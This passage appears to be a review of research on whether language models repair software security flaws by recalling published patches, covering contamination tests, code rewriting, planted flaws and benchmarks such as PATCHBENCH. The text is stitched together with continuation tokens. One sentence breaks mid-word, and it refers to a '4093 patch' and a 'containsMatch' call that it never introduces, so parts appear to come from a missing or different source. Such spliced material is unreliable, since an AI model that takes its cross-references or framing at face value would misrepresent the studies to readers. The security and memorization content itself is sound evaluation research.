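The simplest approach for security repair is to compare a model's results on flaws fixed before and after its training cutoff. There is little published evidence of this kind. Wu and colleagues write that the cutoff had limited effects on patching and writing PoCs in recent cybersecurity benchmarks.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the *PATCHEVAL* benchmark from CVEs published between 2015 and 2025 in Go, JavaScript and Python, including 230 flaws with working tests. Their main results do not separate flaws published before a model's training cutoff from those published after it, though the dates would allow this. They say it is difficult to rule out that the models trained on some of the flaws or patches.

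Their results do show how easily a split could mislead. The models and agents they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, repaired on average 32.5% of flaws whose patch changed one to five lines, and 7.7% of those whose patch changed more than 20. Suppose 60% of the older flaws in a comparison have short patches and 40% have long ones, and the newer flaws have the opposite mix. At these rates, a model would repair 22.6% of the older flaws and 17.6% of the newer ones, a gap of five points even if it recalled no patches.

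In *Multi²Fixer*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memorization explained their repair tool's results by looking at flaws from 2022 onward. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, which was released in 2022. It repaired 30 flaws that needed edits in several places, including five from 2022, one from 2023 and four from 2024. The repairs of flaws from 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that GPT-3.5 could repair some flaws without having seen the fix. But the researchers do not report how many flaws from 2022 onward the tool attempted, so readers cannot compare its success rates on earlier and later flaws. They also divided the flaws by the model's release date, when the training cutoff is what matters.

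Another approach is to ask the model about known flaws. *APPATCH* (2024) gave models some facts about a flaw and asked for others. Most answers were wrong or missing, and the paper concluded that leakage was not serious but acknowledged that it could not rule it out. A model may also be unable to recall a fix from its CVE number but still reproduce it when shown the code.

Researchers could separate exposure from difficulty by testing two models on the same flaws. Suppose the older model's training data ends in January and the newer one's in July:

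| Flaws fixed | Older model repairs | Newer model repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June (only the newer model could have seen the fixes) | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| After July (neither could have) | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

In this invented example, the newer model is 12 points better on flaws neither model has seen, so exposure explains about 8 of the 20 points in the first row. Differences in difficulty between the rows largely cancel because each row compares two models on the same flaws. But with 50 flaws in each row, chance could easily shift the result by ten points, so the test would need several hundred.

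The test setup must also stay the same when researchers compare an old benchmark with a new one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores depend on the model, the prompt, the agent software, the way the source code is packaged and the method of judging a patch. Any of these can change along with the dates. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that switching to a newer benchmark also changes the tasks, so a lower score alone does not isolate the effect of memorization.

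### Public and closed-source code

Private code gives a stronger guarantee, because a model cannot have trained on a patch that nobody published. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on 100 flaws from public Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial tool for checking software quality. The models had to find the flaws but not repair them. Each received the files that the developers had changed in the fix and had to name the methods that needed changing. Naming any one of them counted as a success.

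Average precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, fell from 56% on the public code to 34% on Teamscale. The drop was statistically significant for four of the five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 75% of the public flaws but only 40% of the private ones.

Exposure may explain much of this drop, but Teamscale is one large product from one team, and its flaws may be harder to find. The researchers call their work a case study for this reason. Besides knowledge of the patches, the comparison also removes the model's familiarity with a public project's function names, structure and conventions, which can help it find flaws that were not in its training data. On a code-completion benchmark, Wu and colleagues found up to 60% more exact matches for projects that were in the training data.

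On access-control flaws, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of flaws found, fell from 0.80 on the public code to 0.45 on Teamscale. On injection flaws, it rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67. This would make sense if injection flaws look much the same everywhere, while access control depends on each program's own rules. But only ten injection flaws came from Teamscale, and three of the other models did clearly worse on them than on the public ones.

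Dozono and colleagues also split the public flaws by date into 81 recorded before 2023 and 19 recorded later. The models generally did worse on the later group, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Dozono and colleagues call the split inconclusive. GPT-4o found 80% of the older flaws and 58% of the newer ones, a gap equal to about four of the 19 newer flaws.

The dividing line was also too early. The earliest cutoff among the five models was October 2023, and only one of the 19 later flaws had a CVE record from 2024. Many of the "unseen" flaws could therefore have been in the training data, including nearly all of them for the two Claude models, whose cutoffs were in 2024. A better test would set a separate line for each model and use the date of the fix, since a fix can be public before its CVE record.

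### Seen but unused, unseen but standard

A model can fail to use a patch it trained on. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks on SWE-bench Verified whose patches had survived to the cutoff but which all ten leading entries failed. In 16 of them, the agents mostly changed the wrong part of the code. In one Django task, the developers changed a single line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but Doubao-Seed rewrote a function in the PostgreSQL code that prepares such names for the database. Any memory of the patch was useless, because the model never tried to edit the function that the patch changed. In eight other tasks, the agents fixed only part of the bug, often because they missed one of the places that needed changing.

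When a model saw the patch in training, its success is just as hard to interpret. A model trained on a patch that adds a null check would probably have written the check anyway, so the task is still a fair test of its ability. Dropping every exposed task may leave a smaller, harder benchmark that understates what the model can do.

A patch dated after the training cutoff isn't necessarily new, because it may copy a fix that another project made years earlier. BenchChecker's first step wrongly flagged some projects created after the training data ended, and about 90% of these errors came from older code that the projects had copied.

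It may also be a standard remedy. One of the 2024 flaws that Multi²Fixer repaired was in LangChain, a library for building programs on language models. Its file store joined a key supplied by the user to the path of a storage folder, so a key containing `..` could reach files outside the folder. In simplified form, the repair is:

```python
root = Path(root_path).resolve()
full = (root / key).resolve()
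if not full.is_relative_to(root):
    raise ValueError("key is outside the storage folder")
```

The repair uses the usual fix for such flaws, which is to work out the real path and check that it is still inside the allowed folder. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have seen LangChain's patch, which came out about two years after the model did, so the repair is good evidence against recall. Because the fix is common, the repair is weaker evidence that the model worked it out from the code. The model still had to apply the fix in the right places, which was not trivial. Three other repair tools running on GPT-3.5 failed on the same flaw, two of them with patches that did not stop the PoC.

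## Changing the code so that the published patch no longer fits

Dates and project histories show whether a model probably saw a fix, but not whether it needed to have seen it to repair the flaw. Researchers can test that more directly by changing the vulnerable code so that the published patch fails but someone who knows the general fix pattern can still repair the flaw.

Take the 4093 patch. Suppose researchers rewrite the vulnerable function so that it copies its input into a 512-byte buffer, after three bytes of header:

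```c
/* the altered function */
char buf[512];
memcpy(buf + 3, data, len);

/* the published patch, which now lets long messages through */
if (len > 4093) return -1;

/* a patch that works here */
if (len > 509) return -1;
```

A model that repeats the remembered number fails when the PoC sends 600 bytes, while a model that applies an ordinary length check passes. Altering the code in this way can't distinguish recall from general knowledge for the null check, because the altered function would need the same line, perhaps with a new variable name.

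A model that repairs the altered code has written a patch it could not have copied word for word, though it may have adapted one it remembered. Failure is harder to interpret, because a change that stops the published patch from working may also make the code more unusual or the flaw harder to find.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop doesn't change a program's behavior, so a model that understands a bug should repair it in either form. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* applied this check, called metamorphic testing, to seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model had ten attempts at each Java bug in its original form and ten in its rewritten form. An attempt succeeded if at least one of its patches passed the project's tests.

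On Defects4J, the average success rate fell by 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other five models in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired one bug in jsoup, an HTML library, on all ten attempts before the rewrite and on none after it.

A model that depends on remembered text loses its cue when the text changes. But a model with no memory of the fix may also do worse on code that reads slightly oddly. Newer bugs help to separate the two explanations, since a model is less likely to remember their fixes. The researchers ran three of the models on GitBug-Java as well:

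| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java | GitBug-Java bugs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points | +0.3 points | 37 |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 points | +1.8 points | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.8 points | −8.7 points | 15 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o show the pattern expected from recall, but GPT-4o mini shows the reverse. There are so few newer bugs that none of the GitBug-Java changes is statistically significant. The models may also have seen some of the fixes for those bugs, which date from January to October 2023, and the training data of both GPT-4o models runs to October 2023.

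The comparison includes only bugs that a model had solved at least once in their original form, which also inflates the drop for weak models. If a model has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on any attempt, it succeeds at least once in ten attempts only 40% of the time, and in those cases its measured success rate averages 12.5%. Ten more attempts at the same unchanged bug would average 5%. StarCoder2, the weakest model, fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, about the drop this effect would produce without any rewriting. The effect is much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on 77% of its attempts at the original bugs.

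The link between familiarity and the drop is the better evidence for recall. For the four open models, the researchers sorted the bugs into five groups by negative log-likelihood, their measure of how well a model already predicts a file. The drop was largest for the most familiar files, but for three of the four models it grew again among the least familiar files, where memory is unlikely to be the reason. The correlations between familiarity and the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.40 and cover only the more familiar half of the bugs.

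The effect also depended on the kind of rewrite. Replacing an `else if` with a nested `if` hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o most consistently, while renaming on its own hurt only Gemma 2. Yet renaming breaks a remembered patch most directly, because the old variable names no longer exist. The other models either translated remembered fixes into the new names without trouble or did not rely on the exact text.

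*Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Han, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for security flaws. It tested three small models given extra training on past C and C++ security patches. On the original test functions, the models reproduced the developer patch exactly for 18% to 23% of the flaws. Nine kinds of rewrite each lowered that rate by 3.6 to 8.1 percentage points, and replacing the parameter names with random ones lowered it most.

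Even adding a comment lowered the models' scores by 3.6 to 5.1 points. The published patch still fits a function that has only gained a comment, so a patch that no longer fits can't explain this drop. The models were reacting to superficial changes to the code, which is a weakness whether or not they remembered the fix.

Han and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the training data instead of the code. More than 85% of the exact matches from two of the models, VulRepair and VulMaster, were for functions repaired in the same commit as a function in the training set. They then split the patches by date so that the models trained only on older ones. Exact matches fell from 18.3% to 5.0% for VulRepair and from 20.5% to 5.2% for VulMaster. Newer flaws may differ in other ways, but near-copies of the answers in the training data probably account for much of the original scores.

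### Rewriting code until the old fix is wrong

In their second test, Kong, Xie and Liu took the opposite approach. They changed the buggy code in ways that should rule out the original fix, then checked whether models still wrote it. GPT-3.5 did so for 81.82% of the bugs, and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%. The researchers conclude that the models had very likely memorized the fixes.

In the metamorphic study, a model that fails after the rewrite falls under suspicion. In this one, a model that keeps writing the same patch does. The two readings are compatible, because they apply to different alterations:

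| After the alteration, the published fix is... | If the model writes it again | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| still correct | Expected with or without recall | It lost a remembered cue, or the code became harder to read |
| no longer correct | Recall is likely, unless most programmers would make the same mistake | The altered bug may simply be harder |

Repeating the published patch is therefore strong evidence of recall only when the alteration changes the correct fix. A model that writes 4093 into the function with the 512-byte buffer has almost certainly seen that number before. The misplaced arguments to `containsMatch`, however, would belong in the same positions even if researchers rewrote everything around that call, so a model that had never seen the fix would move them there too.

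A high repetition rate needs a comparison for the same reason that a high match rate does. Researchers could make the same alterations to bugs that developers fixed after the training cutoff, and count how often a model writes the original fix. If that rate were also near 80%, it would mean that the old fix was still the natural answer after the alterations.

### Marking the wrong line

Many repair tests tell the model which lines are vulnerable. Some delete those lines and ask the model to fill the gap, which turns repair into completing familiar text. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) proposes giving the model false locations instead. The paper is a plan for an experiment, with one worked example and no results yet.

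The plan uses Java flaws from the Vul4J and VJBench collections. It also uses VJBench-trans, which contains rewritten versions of such flaws. These rewritten versions have no published fix. Every prompt shows the whole vulnerable function. Two of the four prompt versions also mark the vulnerable lines with the comment `// BUG`, which the researchers will move 2, 4 or 8 lines up or down. They argue that a model that reasons from the marked line will fail when the marker is wrong, while a model that recites a memorized fix will ignore the marker and still succeed.

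The worked example is a short function that copies a list into an array of numbers. In slightly altered form, it contains this loop:

```java
float[] out = new float[size()];
for (int i = 0; i < size(); i++) {
    out[i] = ((COSNumber) getObject(i)).floatValue();   // the flaw
}
return out;
```

The flawed line treats every item as a number without checking, so the program fails when an item is something else. Camporese and Massacci gave GPT-3.5 the function with the marker four lines above the flawed line, on a line that held only the opening brace. They ask how GPT-3.5 could still have written the developers' fix without memorization.

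It could easily happen, because the function has nine lines and only one contains an unchecked cast. A Java programmer who found the marker on a brace would look at the rest of the function, notice the cast and add the usual type check. When the marker was two lines too low, on the `return` statement, GPT-3.5 identified that statement as the flaw and wrote a wrong patch. A model that was only reciting the fix should have ignored this marker as well.

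A drop in success with the wrong marker would show that a model had relied on the marker. If success did not drop, the model might have recalled the fix, or it might have read the whole function and ignored the marker, as a capable engineer would. The VJBench-trans flaws might help distinguish these explanations, since a verbatim memory of the old fix would not fit the rewritten code. If a model ignored the wrong marker on the original flaws but followed it on the rewritten ones, recall would become the better explanation.

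Camporese and Massacci expect a memorizing model to do equally well with small and large errors in the marker. They plan to check this with an equivalence test, a safeguard most repair studies lack, which tests whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. An ordinary significance test cannot establish equal performance, because with few flaws it often finds no difference even when one exists.

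With so few flaws, that margin has to be wide. If a model repairs 10 of 50 flaws under each condition, the true repair rates could still differ by about 13 points in either direction. Results can also be equal because the model does badly under both conditions, as an honest model that follows every wrong marker would at 2 lines and at 8. The plan's comparison with the correctly marked line is needed to tell the two cases apart.

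### Planting new flaws

Researchers can also create a new flaw that nobody has fixed, rather than disguise an old one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared 15 real Java flaws from Vul4J with 41 related artificial ones. Each of 14 models received only the vulnerable function and had one attempt. A patch counted if the code compiled and passed the tests that demonstrate the flaw.

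Of the 15 real flaws, 8 (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni interpret this as a gap in the models' ability to generalize beyond familiar vulnerability patterns.

The way the artificial flaws were made complicates that reading. An earlier project by Garg and others took the repaired functions and had a small language model make changes to them. It kept the changes that brought back the same test failure as the real flaw, which were about 4% of the candidates. One of the real flaws let attackers reach restricted folders through a web address. The developers had added a check on the finished address, and the artificial version runs the check on a different variable:

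```java
// the developers' fix
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(newRelativeUrl).matches()) ...

// the artificial flaw
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(name).matches()) ...
```

The artificial version already contains nearly all of the developers' patch. To repair it, a model has to notice one wrong variable inside a check that looks finished, which may be harder than noticing that a check is missing. A model that remembered the repaired function could also reproduce it to fix the artificial flaw as easily as the real one. So the lower success rate shows that the artificial flaws were harder for these models, but it is poor evidence that memory helped with the real ones.

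The artificial flaws are also unevenly spread, with 23 of the 41 derived from just three of the 15 real flaws. The models appear to have failed on all 23 and on the three originals. One of the three needs a library upgrade, which no model could make from the function alone. Without these 26 flaws, at least one model repaired 8 of 12 real flaws and 10 of 18 artificial ones, so the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 11. The gap is wider for many individual models. GPT-4, for example, repaired 6 of the 12 real flaws and 3 of the 18 artificial ones.

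An exact match with the developers' patch can be weak evidence of recall. One of the successes involved OWASP's ESAPI library, which had encrypted data in a mode that let attackers tamper with messages. All 14 models made exactly the same two edits as the developers, switching to the GCM mode of the AES cipher and requiring a 128-bit authentication tag. Both are standard choices for preventing tampering, so general knowledge explains the match at least as well as recall does.

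Security experts can also write new flaws by hand, as they did for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US defense research agency. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the final used 63 flaws in real open-source projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them from scratch, basing them on past flaws, so that no model could have trained on the answers. A model can't copy a published patch for these new flaws, but general fix patterns still help, since a flaw based on an old one can usually be fixed in the same way.

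The competition has no matching set of real flaws, so its results cannot show how much success depends on recall. Its tasks also varied in difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory. Thirty of the 63 flaws were introduced in a recent code change that the systems were told to examine. A system could sometimes repair such a flaw by undoing part of the change, with no need for recall and little need for a general fix pattern. The protection against recall is also temporary, because the organizers are publishing the challenges and future models may train on them.

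Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, address that problem by keeping some of their tasks secret. For each of their 250 tasks, they take an open-source project with a real CVE and insert new flaws. They check that their tests reject known solutions such as the project's published patch. Agents receive the project and a description of the threats it faces, but no PoC, no location and no hint about the type or number of flaws. They also have no internet access, so they cannot look up the published fix during the task.

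Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of its attempts and solving 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Since a remembered upstream patch would fail, this is good evidence that a leading agent can find and repair flaws that nobody has fixed before. The failures are less informative because an agent may have missed one of several flaws, reached its one-hour limit or declined the request because of a safety filter.

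Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released 100 of the tasks and withheld 150. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.2% of its attempts on the public tasks and 67.0% on the private ones, and across all 11 agents the public and private scores differed by 2.7 points on average. If future models improve on these results much more for the public tasks than for the private ones, the public solutions have probably entered their training data.

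A model might repair a planted flaw from memory even though no patch for it ever existed. The project's code was public before anyone inserted the flaw, so a model that remembers the original file might notice the altered line and restore the old one. An engineer who knows a project well has the same advantage, but the model would lose it in a private codebase.

ZeroDayBench, another benchmark of planted flaws, has 22 tasks based on real CVEs and tests agents with five levels of information about each flaw, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Comparing scores across these levels could show whether an agent fails because it cannot find the flaw or because it cannot repair it. With only 22 tasks, though, each one changes the score by 4.5 points.

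### Moving old flaws into altered code

The most elaborate design transplants a historical flaw into a later version of the same project. Shen and colleagues built PATCHBENCH this way, starting from flaws in the ARVO collection:

1. They kept only flaws whose developer patch lies outside the crash stack, the chain of function calls in the sanitizer's report. They also required the calls that lead to the patched code to overlap by no more than half with those that lead to the crash.
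2. They reversed each developer patch to get a change that puts the flaw back.
3. They searched the project's history for the newest version where that change could be applied, the PoC still caused the same error and the developer patch still stopped it.
4. They rewrote the code around the flaw by renaming variables, changing loops, swapping blocks and operands, and adding confusing code. They also applied one further change to each edited place, such as moving a condition into a new function.
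5. They wrote a reference patch for each altered task by hand. It repairs the root cause and leaves out any unrelated edits from the developer patch.

The fourth step, rewriting the code, stops the published patch from working. The patch still works after the transplant alone, because the researchers required it to. After the rewriting, a model has to at least adapt a remembered fix to new names and a new structure.

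Shen and colleagues then measured how many patches scored above their similarity threshold on PATCHBENCH and on SEC-bench, whose flaws keep their original code:

| Model and agent | SEC-bench | PATCHBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 24.3% | 0.9% |

Codex still solved more than half of the tasks, under stricter checks than SEC-bench's, so much of its repair ability does not depend on reproducing old patches. The comparison cannot show that the similar patches on SEC-bench came from recall and that the altered code prevented it, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

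The first difference is where the fix belongs. On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack. When the developers also repaired the flaw there, an agent that follows the crash report edits the same function and has a good chance of writing similar code. PATCHBENCH excludes all flaws that the developers repaired on the crash stack. A patch in the wrong place cannot resemble the reference patch, whatever the model remembers. About 40% of the patches on PATCHBENCH scored exactly zero, which Shen and colleagues take to mean that the agents edited entirely different places from the reference patch.

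SEC-bench's results show that this difference could be enough. The developer patch lies outside the crash stack for only 92 of its 300 flaws, and for 64% of those 92, Codex still changed a function on the stack. Codex's 22% rate of similar patches amounts to 66 patches. If all 66 came from the other 208 flaws, they would make up 32% of that group, and choosing only flaws whose fix lies outside the stack would have brought the rate to zero without any rewriting of the code.

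The researchers also scored the two benchmarks differently, comparing each agent's patch with the developers' original on SEC-bench but with their own reference patch on PATCHBENCH. Repeating an unrelated edit from the original would therefore raise a model's similarity score on SEC-bench and lower it on PATCHBENCH.

A fairer comparison would test the same flaws in original and altered code. Every task in PATCHBENCH comes from a historical flaw that still exists in its original code, so the same agents could repair both versions. If their patches for the original versions also rarely resembled the developers' patches, the location of the fixes would explain the drop. If about a quarter resembled them, the alteration would more likely be the cause. Running flaws fixed after the training cutoff through the same steps would show how much of the remaining drop comes from code that is harder to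 work with.

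## Correct idiom, wrong repair

On PATCHBENCH, where the published patches no longer fit, Codex failed about two-fifths of the tasks. In nearly all of those failures, its patch stopped the crash the sanitizer reported but left the program vulnerable or changed how it handled ordinary input. Many of the patches put a standard fix, such as a bounds check, in the wrong place. A patch that was not recalled can therefore still show little understanding of the flaw.

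### A type check in the wrong half of mruby

mruby is a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine (VM) then carries them out. The two have to agree on how a method receives its arguments. When a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered slot that the VM reads. When there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into one array and puts the array in a single register. The VM takes a count of 15 to mean that the arguments are in an array.

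The flaw CVE-2022-1276 breaks this agreement. Shen and colleagues trace it from the compiler to the crash:

1. A Ruby program assigns a value to part of a string, using 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument, which is one passed by name.
2. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two more slots, for a total of 15. The compiler should therefore pack the arguments once there are 13 ordinary ones.
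3. The compiler function `gen_assignment` first sets the limit to 13, correctly. A later line compares the count with 14, so the compiler never packs the arguments.
4. The VM sees a count of 15 and assumes that the first register holds an array.
5. The register holds an ordinary value, such as a number. The VM function `mrb_get_args` treats that value as the address of an array and reads memory it should not.

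In simplified code with clearer names:

```c
/* compiler, in gen_assignment */
n = place_arguments(args, has_keywords ? 13 : 14);
if (has_keywords && n == 14)        /* the flaw: n stops at 13 here */
    pack_into_array();

/* virtual machine, in mrb_get_args */
if (count == 15)                    /* 15 means "packed" */
    args = contents_of_array(args[0]);
```

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent left the compiler alone and added a check in the VM that the first register really holds an array. That stopped the reported crash, which is all that SEC-bench requires. It is a surface-level fix, because the root cause is still there and the compiler still produces the wrong instructions.

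As a result, two bugs remain. Other routines in the VM read arguments in the same way but did not get the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. The string method can also misbehave without crashing when its first argument is an array, because the array passes the agent's check and the VM unpacks it as though it were the whole argument list. A call whose first argument is `[0, 5, "x"]` would behave as if the programmer had written `text[0, 5] = "x"`, and the other 14 arguments would have no effect.

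Public records of the flaw mention both places. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, where the program crashes. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276*, an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, lists `gen_assignment` as a function that the developers' commit changed. An agent repeating that commit would have edited the compiler, so the check in the VM almost certainly did not come from recall, which would have produced a better repair. Of the four choices in a patch, the agent made a reasonable one for the template and a wrong one for the place.

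### Why agents stop at the crash

The sanitizer's report shows which function crashed, and patching that function is often enough to block the PoC. Telling an agent to fix the root cause does not by itself prevent patches that only block the PoC. PATCHBENCH gave every agent that instruction, but the only security check it supplied was a command that ran the single PoC.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, ran an earlier repair agent, PatchAgent, ten times on each bug and examined the 24 bugs it never fixed. For nine of them, it did not find or examine the place the developers had changed. For another nine, it looked at the correct line but edited something else, which the researchers blame on the unrelated code that had built up in its context. For the remaining six, it worked on the correct line but wrote patches that did not compile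 or did not stop the crash.

These counts treat the location of the developers' patch as correct, although Wang and colleagues point out that developers often repair symptoms too. The sample is also small and contains only PatchAgent's failures. Still, the results suggest that an agent can find the right place and not repair the flaw there.

### Testing a patch on more than one input

PATCHBENCH contains only flaws whose fix lies away from the crash, so a check at the crash site is rarely a full repair. To catch such checks, Shen and colleagues created many more test inputs for each of the 213 tasks with fuzzers, programs that generate inputs and run them automatically:

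1. A directed fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program for a while and then branches off. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw.
2. An ordinary fuzzer explores the rest of the program. It found a median of four.
3. The researchers run all the inputs on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program form the crashing set, and inputs that crash neither form the benign set.

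Each fuzzer runs for ten minutes. A patch solves the task if it meets four conditions:

- No input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error.
- No input in the benign set causes one either.
- On benign inputs, the program's final output matches that of the copy with the reference patch.
- The program passes every unit test that this copy passes.

The agent's mruby patch could fail this kind of test in two ways. A crashing input that assigns to part of an array would still cause an error, and a call with misread arguments would produce the wrong output.

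Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. These are the percentages of tasks on which four of them met each standard, followed by the average for all 11:

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Preserves behavior | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
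| GPT-5, OpenHands | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

Counting every patch that stops the PoC as a success inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It can also rank agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 stopped the PoC 18 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Every agent failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks, and a larger budget would probably not have helped much. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its solve rate from 59.2% to 61.5%.

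The figure of 1.83 probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws. On SEC-bench, most of the developers' fixes were on the crash stack, where an agent's patch is more likely to be right. But PATCHBENCH's checks miss some bad patches. In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause unfixed. Excluding those patches, Codex's solve rate would be about 55%.

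### What the failed patches did

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. Of these, 41 were incomplete local checks, which guard the spot named in the sanitizer's report but leave other routes to the same flaw open. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged a buffer just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays and overflowed those instead. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had a similar share of incomplete local checks, 47 of 87.

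Other patches stopped the crashes but changed what the program did. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces the program returned. Buttercup, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, avoided an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. A few patches used conditions so broad that they rejected valid input.

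The researchers reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, to check whether comparing with the reference version penalizes correct patches that are merely different. None of the 18 had fixed the vulnerability. This is good evidence that the comparison is sound, though it covers one agent and only the patches that no other check had caught.

### The right check with the wrong limit

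A patch can use the right remedy in the right place and still fail because the limit is slightly off. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, give an example from plexus-utils, a library that the Java build tool Maven uses. When the library unpacked an archive, a file named `../escape.txt` could land outside the destination folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the path of the folder. In 2025 they had to repair the check. In simplified form:

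```java
// 2016
if (!filePath.startsWith(folderPath)) reject();

// 2025
if (!filePath.startsWith(folderPath + "/")
        && !filePath.equals(folderPath)) reject();
```

If the destination is `/tmp/x/target`, an attacker can name a file `../target_EVIL/f`, which lands at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. The 2016 check accepts that path because it starts with `/tmp/x/target`, even though the file is in a neighboring folder. Adding the slash makes the check match the folder's full name, so it rejects the path. The 2025 version also converts both paths to a standard form before comparing them.

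A model that recalled the 2016 patch would have copied the mistake, and one that knew only the general idea of comparing the start of the path could have made it independently. Either way, matching the developers' code would not have meant that the repair was correct.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a repair system that looks for such gaps. One agent writes an exploit for the flaw, another writes a patch that blocks it, and the first then tries a different exploit for the same flaw on the patched program. Across 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the first agent found a new working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one.

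They then scored the final patches on exploits that the agents had never seen, and compared them with patches that Claude Code had written in a single pass:

| Exploits used for scoring | Claude Code, single pass | With repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the developers' patch | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Still working after the developers' patch | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The second row also bears on recall. By definition, an exact copy of the developers' patch would block none of those exploits. Claude Code blocked 42.1% of them in a single pass, so for many of these flaws it must have written a patch that differed from the official one and was better in at least one respect.

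### Tests that the developers wrote

PATCHBENCH compares a patch's behavior with that of a reference patch that researchers prepared by hand. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* uses evidence that is easier to obtain, the tests that maintainers add when they fix a bug. These developer's tests, as Le, Shi and Xing call them, check whether the program behaves as the maintainers intended on inputs close to the one that caused the problem.

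In one example, the call `range(9.9, '0')` could crash PHP. The `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, and here one endpoint is a number and the other a string. To check whether both endpoints were strings, the function added their internal type numbers and compared the sum with the total for two strings. A mixed pair can reach the same total, just as 5 + 7 equals 6 + 6, and the function then read a non-string value as a string.

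Two patches stop the crash. The developers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check of each endpoint's type, so that mixed pairs go to the code for numbers. A more defensive patch checks the types just before the unsafe read and raises an error if either endpoint is not text. This is a familiar remedy, and it passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately allows mixed endpoints and converts the text to a number, so `range(9.9, '0')` should return a list counting down from 9.9 to 0.9. The defensive patch raises an error instead, so it fails the developers' new test, which checks for exactly that list.

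Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They tested three Claude models on these bugs, giving each model a description of the bug and instructions for building the project, but not the PoC.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
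| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the PoC failed the developer's test. The existing tests caught few of these, because they date from before the fix and rarely cover the behavior in question.

From the oldest model to the newest, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 points and the PoC rate by 12.5, although the researchers say the developer's-test rate improved much more slowly. Most of the gain in the developer's-test rate came with Opus 4.7. The gap between the two rates is large, but it was shrinking by the last model they tested, and all three models are now some way behind the best.

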